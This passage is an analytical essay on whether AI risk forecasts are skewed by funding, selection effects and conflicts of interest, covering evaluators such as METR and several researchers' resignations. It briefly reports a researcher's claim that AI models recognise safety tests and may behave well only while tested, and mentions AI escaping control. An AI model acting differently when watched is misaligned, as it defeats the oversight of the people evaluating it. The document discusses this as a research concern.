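If the researcher had said 20%, the newcomer would have arrived at 3.8%. Deferring like this is often sensible, but it becomes a problem when a reader counts the newcomer's forecast as independent evidence, or when the researcher grows more confident because so many people now say 10%.

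Statisticians have a formula for how much such agreement is worth. If $n$ forecasters are equally accurate and any two of them have errors with correlation $\rho$, their average is as reliable as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. With 100 forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about two. Nobody has measured the correlation among AI risk forecasters, but it is surely well above zero when so many of them have read the same authors and talked to the same people. The formula says nothing about direction. Shared reading could make everyone's estimate too low.

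Forecasts can spread beliefs as well as record them. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, list four ways the field developed and spread its central ideas: online community-building (including web forums and career advice), AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A student who gets career advice, a reading list and forecasts from the same community might easily mistake them for three independent sources.

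Universities could in principle supply more independent opinions. But Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem. They escaped some of academia's bad habits and perhaps lost some of its strengths. One such strength, when academic review works, is that reviewers don't have to care whether the cause succeeds.

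### Why the other side writes less

People who believe that AI may kill everyone have more reason to write articles and answer objections than people who believe it won't. Funding widens this gap, because nobody spends an amount comparable to the AI safety grants on researchers who argue that the danger is small. AI companies do pay for political campaigns, but they can campaign against a regulation without carefully estimating the probability of extinction.

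People who write against AI risk tend to have some motive besides disagreement, such as anger at the movement, political loyalty or the fun of mocking strange beliefs. A student who looks up both sides will probably find polished, well-referenced essays arguing that the risk is serious and insults from those who reject it. This contrast is weak evidence about the risk itself, because it would look about the same whether the risk was large or negligible.

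The quieter side is not necessarily right. The scientists who correctly warned that industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer were more motivated than the people who weren't worried. Fossil fuel companies had reason to pay climate change deniers, who produced plenty of material and were wrong. Readers can only guess how good the case against AI risk would be if a hundred people had worked on it full time.

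### Holman and Bruner's model

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, showed how much selection alone can change a field. They began with a medical disaster involving drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about these drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and tested whether patients lived longer, which took years. Two other researchers, Joel Morganroth and Winkle, tested whether the drugs made heartbeats regular, which took days or weeks and gave more encouraging results.

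Drug companies funded the faster method. They arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs, and when Winkle found signs of deadly side effects, they cancelled his contracts. The researchers they favoured published a great deal and became influential. In 1989 a large trial found that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands. Yet Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after he took the companies' money.

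To rule out unconscious corruption, Holman and Bruner simulated scientists whom funding could not influence. The model works like this:

1. Twenty scientists compare two options. Giving no drug succeeds 50% of the time, and giving the drug succeeds 45% of the time.
2. Their methods differ, so some would record a higher success rate for the drug than others. The model draws each scientist's rates at random from a normal distribution around the true values.
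3. In each round, every scientist tests whichever option he or she believes is better. Scientists begin with between 50 and 100 trials a round. They then revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, using their own results and their contacts' results.
4. A company funds every scientist whose method gives the drug a success rate above 48%. The money pays for 20 or 100 extra trials a round and has no effect on the scientist's beliefs or methods.
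5. In each round there is a 2% chance that one scientist leaves. A newcomer copies the method of an existing scientist, and scientist $k$, who runs $E_k$ trials, is chosen with probability $E_k/\sum_n E_n$.

Company money made the scientists much less likely to settle on the better option, and larger grants had a stronger effect. There was no such effect when all the scientists used the same method, because the company had nobody to favour.

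In a simplified version, four strict scientists record a 35% success rate for the drug, twelve record the true rate of 45%, and four lenient ones record 55%. Each runs 75 trials of the drug. Without funding, the errors cancel and the pooled rate is 45%. A company then funds 100 extra trials for each lenient scientist. Each new generation of scientists copies each method in proportion to the number of trials run with it, rounded to whole people.

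| Generation | Strict, accurate and lenient scientists | Lenient share of trials | Pooled success rate of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 12, 4 | 37% | 47.1% |
| 2 | 3, 10, 7 | 56% | 49.5% |
| 3 | 2, 7, 11 | 74% | 51.8% |
| 4 | 1, 4, 15 | 88% | 53.5% |

By the third generation the drug appears to work better than no treatment, although nobody has cheated or changed methods. Running more trials wouldn't correct this, because the error is in how most of the scientists now measure success.

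The original model assumes that the company knows in advance what a scientist's method will show, which no real funder does. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) removed that assumption. Its simulated company learned about each scientist from results as they came in, and it could still pull the field away from the truth.

### Whether the model fits AI safety grants

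The model describes AI safety only if researchers use honest methods that lead to different estimates of risk, and they do. Forecasters who break a catastrophe into required steps tend to get lower estimates, and their critics reply that disaster could happen in many ways that such a breakdown leaves out. The model also requires that grants make recipients more productive and more likely to train newcomers, which funders say is largely the purpose of their grants.

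It is less clear that funders favour methods that give high estimates. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, could do so because it usually finds its own grantees. But Joseph Carlsmith wrote one of the best-known step-by-step breakdowns while on its staff, and a funder that wanted alarming estimates would avoid that kind of analysis.

Another assumption of the model is that the company favours the less accurate method. If a funder favours the more accurate one, the same process moves the field toward the truth. A drug company profits from selling a useless drug, whereas a philanthropist gains nothing obvious from a false alarm and could spend the money on fighting malaria instead. This difference matters, but it offers limited protection against bias, because a sincere donor with a mistaken view of which researchers are sensible would produce the same table.

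Cardiology eventually had a trial that counted deaths. AI risk has no equivalent, so an error in the estimates could last longer.

More funders would not automatically solve the problem. When Holman and Bruner added an independent agency to their model that rewarded the most productive scientists, the bias got worse, because company money had helped make the scientists it funded productive. The agency did better when it ignored work the company had paid for. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto found that a funder who gave out money at random counteracted the bias effectively. An AI safety funder could try this cheaply by setting aside part of its budget for a lottery among competent applicants.

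### Paid criticism and open disagreement

Defenders can point out that the effective altruism movement pays people to criticize its ideas, which drug companies seldom do. It has held one contest for criticism of effective altruism and another for essays that challenge its views on AI. Open Philanthropy funded a study of lab-grown meat that was much less optimistic than one funded by the product's supporters. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited superforecasters regardless of their views on AI and paid them to study the risk and debate it with worried specialists. The superforecasters' estimates were much lower than the specialists'.

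The prize contest is good evidence against a plot to manufacture alarm, but it does less to correct an imbalance, because prizes are an unreliable income. People who work on AI safety get a monthly salary, while one regular critic reports earning nothing from a long series of sceptical articles. Paying a few sceptics for several years, whatever they concluded, would do more to correct the imbalance than another contest.

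Effective altruists also give their critics uneven attention. When the philosopher Leif Wenar attacked the movement in a magazine article, prominent members wrote replies and argued about it at length. Around the same time, the philosopher David Thorstad published a careful academic case against the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself beyond human control, and few of them responded.

Defenders also say that a community under heavy social pressure would not disagree so openly. Members who put the risk near 5% argue in public with others who put it above 80%, and readers of the movement's forum often vote for posts that accuse it of bias. The disagreement is real but narrower than it seems. Estimates of 5% and 80% differ by a factor of 16, while hardly anyone in the community gives a number between 0.001% and 5%, a range that spans a factor of 5,000. One sceptic suspects that many people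 who say 5% mean that they can't rule the risk out.

Researchers' interest in their subject is not a good reason to ignore their forecasts, since every field, including volcanology, attracts people who think its subject matters. But someone can become a volcanologist without believing that an eruption is likely, and volcanologists who are too pessimistic will learn so from the record of eruptions. AI safety researchers often chose their work because they already thought the danger was high, and they have much less opportunity to correct their forecasts against events. Their average estimate therefore shouldn't be treated as if they had joined the field with no opinion.

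## The reply that the concern came before the money

Defenders of the forecasters agree that many of them worried about AI before working on it, and argue that money therefore can't have caused the worry. They add that some people gave up money to warn the public, and that eminent scientists from outside the movement reached similar conclusions. Alexander (2026) makes all three arguments in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, but against critics of the AI companies. Some of these arguments are weaker against critics of the movement.

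### An answer to a different charge

Alexander's opponents think that AI companies warn of extinction to make money. Some say the warnings are advertising, because a product powerful enough to kill everyone would also seem capable of office work. Others say that talk of extinction distracts the press from plagiarism and water use. The most popular theory is that the companies want to frighten governments into letting only a few well-connected companies build AI. Alexander replies that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that any such plot would be stupid.

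Showing that a plot would be stupid does not answer the charge of movement bias, because recruitment and friendship can skew a community that has no plan. The argument from outside experts is also somewhat weaker against this charge. One of Alexander's examples, Paul Christiano, left OpenAI in 2021 to found an AI alignment nonprofit and later put the chance of doom at 50% shortly after AI reaches human level. Someone who has left an AI company has less reason to advertise its products. But safety nonprofits depend heavily on the donors whom the movement's critics distrust, so a researcher who moves to one may replace one conflict of interest with another. Alexander's survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, is more useful because it reaches well beyond the movement.

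Alexander has a stake in the question too, since he wrote *AI 2027* with Daniel Kokotajlo, another of his examples. But readers can check the dates and documents he cites without trusting him.

### Amodei's views in 2013 and 2017

The best-documented case is Dario Amodei's. On 27 October 2013 he debated strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others who were worried that superintelligence might destroy humanity. The record is 62 pages long. OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet exist, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry. Open Philanthropy's large AI safety grants also came later, so neither those grants nor a company's share price can explain why he was discussing the danger in 2013.

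By 2017 Amodei worked at OpenAI. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he and Christiano made up the company's safety team, and that he hoped organisations building AI would cooperate instead of racing. The same year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as an adviser. According to a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Hedley suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI labs might form a coalition and eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept asking how the company could raise more money.

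This episode is strong evidence against the charge of corporate hype. When AI companies proposed in 2026 to coordinate and slow down, cynics suspected a scheme to shut out smaller competitors. But Amodei's adviser had made a similar proposal inside OpenAI nine years earlier, when Amodei had no company of his own to protect. A suggestion to colleagues that everyone build AI more cautiously is also unlikely to have been marketing.

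The 2017 evidence is weaker against the charge of movement bias, because OpenAI received its Open Philanthropy grant that year. The 2013 debate came before the grant, but Amodei was already talking to Yudkowsky. Torres goes further and counts Amodei "among the very first EAs", a label Amodei has not adopted. Amodei may have sought out Yudkowsky's circle because he was already worried, which would be a selection effect, or he may have learned to worry from them. The debate took place after they had met, so it can't show which happened, but something Amodei wrote before he knew any of them might.

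Someone can also have been worried early without having given a high estimate early. Amodei now puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, but the 2017 remarks that Alexander quotes contain no probability. Someone who thought the risk was 2% could have given the same interview. If money or status had later raised that estimate to 20%, the concern would still have come before the money.

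Money can also keep people worried who would otherwise have changed their minds. Suppose that 100 people each put the risk at 20% before any of them received a grant. Over the next ten years, the evidence would have persuaded 40 of them to lower their estimates to 2%, which would bring the average down to

$$0.6 \times 20\% + 0.4 \times 2\% = 12.8\%.$$

But 30 of those 40 take jobs in AI safety and never reconsider. The average is then

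$$0.9 \times 20\% + 0.1 \times 2\% = 18.2\%.$$

All 100 can truthfully say they were worried before the money came, yet the money has raised the group's average by more than five percentage points. The early record is good evidence against the claim that grants created the alarm among the movement's founders, but weak evidence against the claim that grants made the alarm larger or helped it last.

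### Giving up money in order to warn

When Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. According to Alexander, the refusal could have cost him $2 million in equity. He later started a nonprofit that warns about AI, and he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Whether or not OpenAI ever cancelled the equity, he refused when he might have lost it, and someone who was only pretending to be worried would probably have signed.

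Clauses like this also create a publication filter that works against alarming claims. A former employee who signs one can't openly accuse the company of carelessness, so the number of public complaints may understate how many former employees have them.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew far more attention. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Coxon, 27, had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In early September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving. He accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence, and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views within days.

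Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and employees there own none of their equity until they have stayed for six. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he therefore had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars. Earlier researchers who resigned over safety had usually worked for years and presumably left with vested shares, so Coxon's departure was unusually expensive. But he still owns equity in OpenAI, so he would profit if frightening people about AI really made AI companies more valuable.

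Both men's decisions are good evidence that they meant what they said, but much weaker evidence that the danger is as great as they think, because someone who is sincerely mistaken will make the same sacrifice as someone who is right. We also can't infer much about how high their risk estimates are from the size of the sacrifice. By Gowers's arithmetic, if being free to speak lets a researcher lower the chance of extinction by one in a million, that saves an expected 8,000 lives. Giving up $2 million for that comes to $250 a life, which most effective altruists would consider a bargain. A researcher could make this calculation whether they believed the total risk was 80% or 1%.

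Some critics accept that the fear is sincere but reject it anyway. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, describes the worried researchers as young men who got "spooked by their own card tricks" and who lack the evidence and credentials for their claims. Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Coxon's warning, because Bode mostly attacks the idea that software will soon become conscious. Coxon warned about systems that improve themselves and escape control, which they might do without being conscious. But Bode is right that a frightened expert can be wrong, and that working on a technology doesn't make someone an expert on how societies cope with it.

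Coxon's resignation would be stronger evidence about the risk itself if he had seen something inside the companies that outsiders could not. According to The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he told TIME that no single breakthrough had made him leave. He had concluded that AI progress was speeding up and that the systems were not under control. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would lead companies to skip steps in overseeing their models.

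Coxon's most specific observation was that AI models recognise when people are testing them, which he called "just a daily fact" of the work. A model that recognises a safety test might behave well only during the test. Other researchers can check this observation without judging his motives. But an argument from it to human extinction by 2030 needs many more steps, and his willingness to give up his equity does not support them.

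His resignation is better evidence for his claim about his colleagues. He had worked among the people who build these systems, and another of them, Evan Hubinger, publicly supported him. Anyone who thinks the companies' researchers are only pretending to be afraid has to explain why one of them would give up so much money to keep pretending.

### Goertzel's objection

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, argues that Coxon was a committed believer in AI doom before he joined either company. He thinks the press reversed the order of events by describing a programmer who took a fresh look at his own work and was horrified.

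Goertzel points to Coxon's 2021 fellowship at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly received money from two effective altruist funds. According to the Capital Research Center, Coxon also received $20,159 in 2022 from a scholarship programme for work on the long-term future. The programme belonged to Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures. Goertzel admits that the exact sum is now "online gossip", because records of individual awards no longer seem to be public.

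The fellowship alone proves little, since many people study at institutions without sharing their donors' beliefs. The scholarship is stronger evidence, if the report of it is correct. *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026) also reports that Coxon was still at school when he came across Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which argues that a rogue AI could threaten humanity's existence. Goertzel is probably right that Coxon was worried before he joined OpenAI.

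If Bostrom's book convinced Coxon at school, he was worried about AI before an AI company paid him and years before the scholarship. That gives little support to the theory that corporate hype explains his fear, or to the theory that movement money created it. But Bostrom's arguments are among the movement's favourites, so Coxon may well have got his view of AI from the movement's recommended reading long before it funded him.

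The objection does more to weaken Coxon's value as a witness. If he had arrived at OpenAI unconcerned and become frightened there, a reader could reasonably infer that the work was alarming. But a person who arrives already worried is likely to see the same work as confirmation. Even so, Coxon's willingness to help train these models changed after three years. Goertzel suspects that he timed his exit for maximum effect, but grants that his fear "seems heartfelt".

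Coxon is not the only person affected by this problem. As Goertzel points out, 80,000 Hours has for years advised people who worry about AI to take jobs at the leading companies and change them from within. If many followed that advice, some of the alarm among the companies' researchers is a selection effect, and outsiders should be careful about treating it as a report of what the researchers found there. The most informative insiders would be people who joined for the science or the salary, with no earlier interest in AI risk. A company could ask every new employee to estimate the risk on the first day and again each year.

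### Hinton and Bengio

The defenders' best examples are scientists whose careers did not depend on the movement. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. In 2023 Hinton left Google to speak freely about the danger and put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at between 10% and 50%. Bengio became an activist the same year and said he regretted his life's work. Alexander describes both as unaffiliated with any major AI company, which is true of Hinton only after he resigned.

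If Hinton and Bengio had reached their views entirely on their own, together they would provide about as much evidence as 100 equally accurate forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5.

Neither man needed the movement's money to make a career, and both had a strong personal reason to resist the conclusion, since few people want to believe that their greatest achievement may kill everyone. But vanity may also have made the conclusion attractive. Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the technology industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations are dangerous because they are products of genius. A scientist who says that his invention could end the world is also claiming that it is extraordinarily powerful. For a Nobel laureate, though, that temptation seems weaker than the wish to have done no harm.

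It is harder to tell where they got the argument. By 2023, Bostrom's book was nine years old and Stephen Hawking had warned about AI repeatedly, so both men could have absorbed the case for extinction without meeting an effective altruist. Ball thinks the whole public has absorbed something similar from a long history of stories about intelligent machines. An outside expert who borrowed the movement's reasoning would probably have picked up its mistakes too.

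Hinton and Bengio are more independent of the movement on some parts of the case that AI threatens extinction than on others. One part is the claim that AI systems will soon surpass people at most intellectual work. Hinton and Bengio can judge this from their own research at least as well as anyone in the movement. Another part is about what such systems would do. The standard arguments on this are Bostrom's. He argues that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal, pursued hard enough, gives the system a reason to seize resources and remove obstacles. Hinton and Bengio's decades of training neural networks help them less in judging these arguments.

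Even if Hinton and Bengio took the argument from others, their acceptance of it is some evidence that it contains no obvious technical mistake. They were outsiders capable of finding one, and scientists often find errors in claims about their own subject. If they did borrow the argument, their support is more like a favourable review of an existing study than a second study with the same result.

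An expert's endorsement means less when an equally qualified expert disagrees. LeCun has said he isn't worried, and he also helped to invent deep learning, so anyone who listens to Hinton and Bengio for that reason should listen to him too. Alexander mentions this disagreement only in brackets, adding that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

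## Financial interests that pull in other directions

Yann LeCun's company gives him a reason to say AI is safe, just as a grant gives a safety researcher a reason to say it is dangerous. Some defenders of the forecasters conclude that a reader who investigates only the worried people's motives is biased too. Suppose ten forecasters all have something to gain from their answers, and five put the risk at 20% and five at 2%, for an average of 11%. Excluding the worried five because they have a stake lowers the average to 2%, and excluding the other five for the same reason raises it to 20%, but neither choice adds any information about AI.

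This is a good argument for looking for conflicts of interest on every side, but it doesn't show that the conflicts are equally large or that they cancel out. That depends on what each group stands to gain and whether its members act in line with their interests.

### The commercial interest in playing risk down

AI developers' careers, stock options and research funding depend on their freedom to keep building. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, argued that this makes it very hard for them to accept that their product may be unsafe. If they concede that it may be, they may face extra safety costs, a moratorium or even a ban. Tobacco companies told the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and oil companies denied that fossil fuels were changing the climate despite knowing better. Yampolskiy also reports that after a paper discussed how someone could deliberately build a malicious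 AI, senior researchers contacted its authors because they were worried about the effect on funding.

Yampolskiy is an AI safety researcher, and part of the paper favours safety researchers too much. It calls most AI researchers the "wrong experts" because they don't specialise in safety. A reader who accepted this would rely mostly on people who chose their specialty because they were already worried about AI.

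Industry money also reaches universities. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) examined the published CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 professors whose funding status they could determine, 77 (52%) had received grants or awards directly from large technology companies. Among those who had published on AI ethics, 19 of 33 (58%) had, or 32 of 33 when student funding and past jobs were also counted.

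These figures stop in 2020 and cover only four elite departments. Abdalla and Abdalla couldn't determine the direct funding of another 118 professors, 44% of the total. They compare technology companies to the tobacco industry, whose lawyers refused to fund any proposal that acknowledged smoking was dangerous, but they do not accuse technology companies of trying to influence academics. Lawsuits exposed the tobacco companies' intentions, and nobody has comparable documents about technology companies.

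The study shows how many professors took company money, but it doesn't compare their conclusions with those of professors who didn't. The companies don't seem to have singled out ethicists, because the share among all AI professors with known funding was also 58%. Google has made the same kind of accusation itself, questioning a campaign group's work against it because Oracle, which had a reason to hurt Google, funded the group.

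The financial interest in playing down AI risk is easiest to see in politics. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums), launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investor Ron Conway. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the PAC aimed to discourage AI regulation and spent $8.2 million opposing one New York congressional candidate, Alex Bores. Bores lost, but the winner has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

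By October 2026, the committee had reported no new donations for the previous quarter, Conway reportedly regretted giving, and Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected. Hashim and Irwin are not neutral observers, because they write for Transformer, whose reporting helped provoke those objections, but the spending figures come from public filings. The filings show what some investors want from Congress more clearly than what they believe about AI risk, because someone could put the risk of extinction at 10% and still expect regulation to make things worse.

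### The alleged interest in playing risk up

Alexander rejected the theories that AI companies warn of extinction as a form of advertising (hype) or to get rules that shut out smaller competitors (regulatory capture). His evidence was mainly who was worried and when, but the companies' behaviour provides a separate test of both theories.

If the hype theory is right, warnings should make AI companies more valuable. Anthropic listed its shares ten weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation post and raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing ever, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Ten weeks of talk about extinction evidently did not scare investors away, but they may simply have liked the company's sales growth. The Associated Press story that KQED published mentions warnings about AI's risks alongside high borrowing costs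 and turmoil at Nvidia when it describes the sector's volatility, which is the opposite of what the hype theory predicts. Economists can now check how Anthropic's share price moves in the hours after a prominent warning.

If the capture theory is right, companies should support rules that burden their competitors more than themselves. The theory fits Leading the Future's donors badly, because they paid to prevent regulation. Anthropic is a better candidate, since it backs Public First, a political group that supports AI safety. But in 2025 Anthropic also endorsed California's SB 53, which exempts developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less from its strictest requirements. A company trying to shut out small competitors would be unlikely to support such a law.

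A company could also capture oversight more subtly, by choosing its own inspectors and hoping that governments don't send stricter ones. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The company is paying the consulting firm Accenture to do some of this work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. This is some evidence that Anthropic isn't trying to keep the government out, though weak evidence, because such a statement is easy to make.

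Both theories also assume that everyone in a company wants the same thing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, funded a campaign against regulation, and OpenAI's employees forced him to pull back. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have given money to safety committees, and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies endorsed slowing development in July. Many of these people presumably own shares, so if equity determined what people said about risk, they would have supported Brockman.

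The behaviour of some investors and executives is therefore clear evidence of an interest in playing risk down. The evidence for deliberate exaggeration is much weaker. Anthropic's warnings are compatible with it, but the company has also supported rules and inspections that a company exaggerating risk would have good reason to avoid.

### Who attacked the AI safety advocates

Coxon's resignation also set off a wave of attacks on people who warn about AI. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, written for the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was responsible. With the help of AI tools, Johnston ran keyword searches on X, collected more than 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks. He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", connecting AI safety to the "woke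 left" and criticising METR.

Most of these arguments were old, but all of them surged immediately after Coxon resigned on 8 September. Johnston found that much of the activity came from an overlapping group of accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and political operatives working for them. The group included Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Andreessen Horowitz. Some prolific accounts had no known ties to the industry, though, and a few belonged to people on the left who consider the safety warnings industry hype. Johnston concluded that the charge of running a paid campaign applies as much to the accusers as to their targets.

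Johnston has a stake in this too. He founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns to hold AI companies to their safety promises, so the attacks were aimed at people like him. But he concedes that well-funded groups are working hard to spread the message about AI risk, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

The analysis is good evidence that people with industry ties were prominent in the attacks. It is weaker evidence of coordination, because a resignation post with 173 million views would have made critics post at the same time even if they had never spoken to each other. The searches also covered only attacks. Similar searches for posts defending Coxon would probably find many accounts with ties to safety organisations and their donors. Without that comparison, a reader can't tell which side's campaign depends more on paid advocates.

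### Safety donors who own AI shares

Some of the largest donors to AI safety have made money from the companies they worry about. Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and an observer on its board. According to a New York Times article quoted by Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, he and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. Bass says it is Good Ventures, their foundation, and that the stake grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. If that is right, a 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost the foundation

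$$0.1 \times \$7.7 \text{ billion} = \$770 \text{ million},$$

which is more than the field's main funders together gave to AI safety in 2025.

Future donations depend even more on share prices. In September 2026 Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, predicted that AI wealth would soon add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. He assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares. Stan concluded that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how highly investors value the frontier companies.

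Anthropic went public on 19 November. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, reported a closing price of $97 a share. At the initial offering price, the seven co-founders' promise to give away 80% of their equity was worth $112 billion, but Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, pointed out that the promise isn't binding and that its value depends on the share price. Even if they keep the promise, their remaining 20% is worth $28 billion at the offering price, or about $4 billion each on average. The money may arrive slowly, because many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring.

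Bass expects these holdings to make the safety movement's warnings louder. But an investor in Anthropic also has a reason to oppose anything that would slow the company down, including public fear. Moskovitz told the Times on the day of the listing that Anthropic and its competitors should "slow down and stop racing", the opposite of what one would expect from a shareholder. He had less to lose by saying this than he would have in 2024, however, because a fall in the shares would now hurt the nonprofit instead of him.

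A donor could have both biases, exaggerating the danger of AI in general while understating the danger of Anthropic's models. In that case, organisations that depend on the donor would probably rate Anthropic's models as less dangerous than equally dangerous models from other companies.

### Whether METR and Redwood are independent

This possibility matters most for METR, because forecasters use its measurements directly and it now reviews Anthropic from the inside. Bass claims that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" and that it depends on the growth of Good Ventures' Anthropic stock.

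METR's list of its funders does not support this. The list includes the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures is on it. METR accepts no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. The rule on employees appears to be fairly new, since METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, once said METR was open to such donations as long as they made up less than half of its funding.

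But some money with links to Anthropic does reach METR. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, traced $10 million of METR's recent funding to a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had paid for. Gyges suspects that everyone involved knew where the money would end up, but admits having no proof. METR also thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, and Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Schmidt took part. METR's donor list gives no amounts, so outsiders can't tell from it how much METR would lose if these donors stopped giving.

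Gyges's more serious objections mostly concern METR's relationship with AI companies, not grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares an office building with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. METR also accepts free use of the companies' models, which would otherwise cost it a great deal. It has about 35 employees to examine Anthropic, which has thousands and can end the arrangement whenever it likes. All of this gives METR a reason to be gentle with Anthropic, so if Gyges is right, METR's published assessments are more likely to understate the danger than to exaggerate it.

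METR's founder wrote that the organization is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", and argued that it has to hire people who might otherwise work at AI companies because the companies' safety arguments are now so technical. METR's policy is to avoid conflicts where possible and disclose the rest. It asks staff to consider whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust the assessment "materially less". Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, thinks many outsiders would trust it less. He asks how people would feel if investors in BP and Shell funded the charities that paid for inspecting oil companies.

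Redwood Research depends more visibly on one donor, because it is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. It also investigated OpenAI's agents at OpenAI's invitation. A donor with Anthropic shares might welcome a harsh report about a competitor, while an investigator hoping for another invitation might prefer a mild one. Redwood could reasonably answer that a grant it has already received doesn't depend on one investigation's findings, but that answer would be less reassuring when the grant comes up for renewal.

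Other evaluators have closer financial ties to the companies than METR does. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its revenue in 2025 came from Anthropic employees' personal holdings and another 6% from OpenAI employees'. METR would have refused those donations. Bak-Coleman (2026) found in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that evaluators' shared standard doesn't cover pending job offers and allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they are evaluating. Requiring their largest donors to disclose such equity would add little burden and answer much of the criticism.

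### The complaint that the movement is too friendly

Another critic, Williams, draws the opposite lesson from the same connections, arguing that effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies to lead the opposition to them, and too willing to let AI inherit the future. The connections are close. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Page Hedley, the lawyer who once advised OpenAI, later worked for the safety funder Longview Philanthropy, co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute and now runs an organisation that evaluates AI companies.

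Bass and Williams disagree about the direction of the bias, but both could be right if they mean different judgements. Having friends at Anthropic might not change someone's estimate that AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, but it could make that person less willing to say that Anthropic should stop. Because an author can be alarmist about the danger and still be timid about what to do, checking whether ties have distorted a forecast requires looking at the forecast itself.

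### Mechanize, MIRI and the argument about salaries

In 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a startup that hopes to eventually automate all valuable work in the economy, published the essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argued that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, relies on stories and untestable claims instead of evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about AI.

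One effective altruist found the essay's arguments reasonable but had trouble trusting people whose business was speeding up AI. Another replied that the same doubt applies to people who warn of extinction. MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and donors would probably stop giving if the two men announced that extinction was very unlikely.

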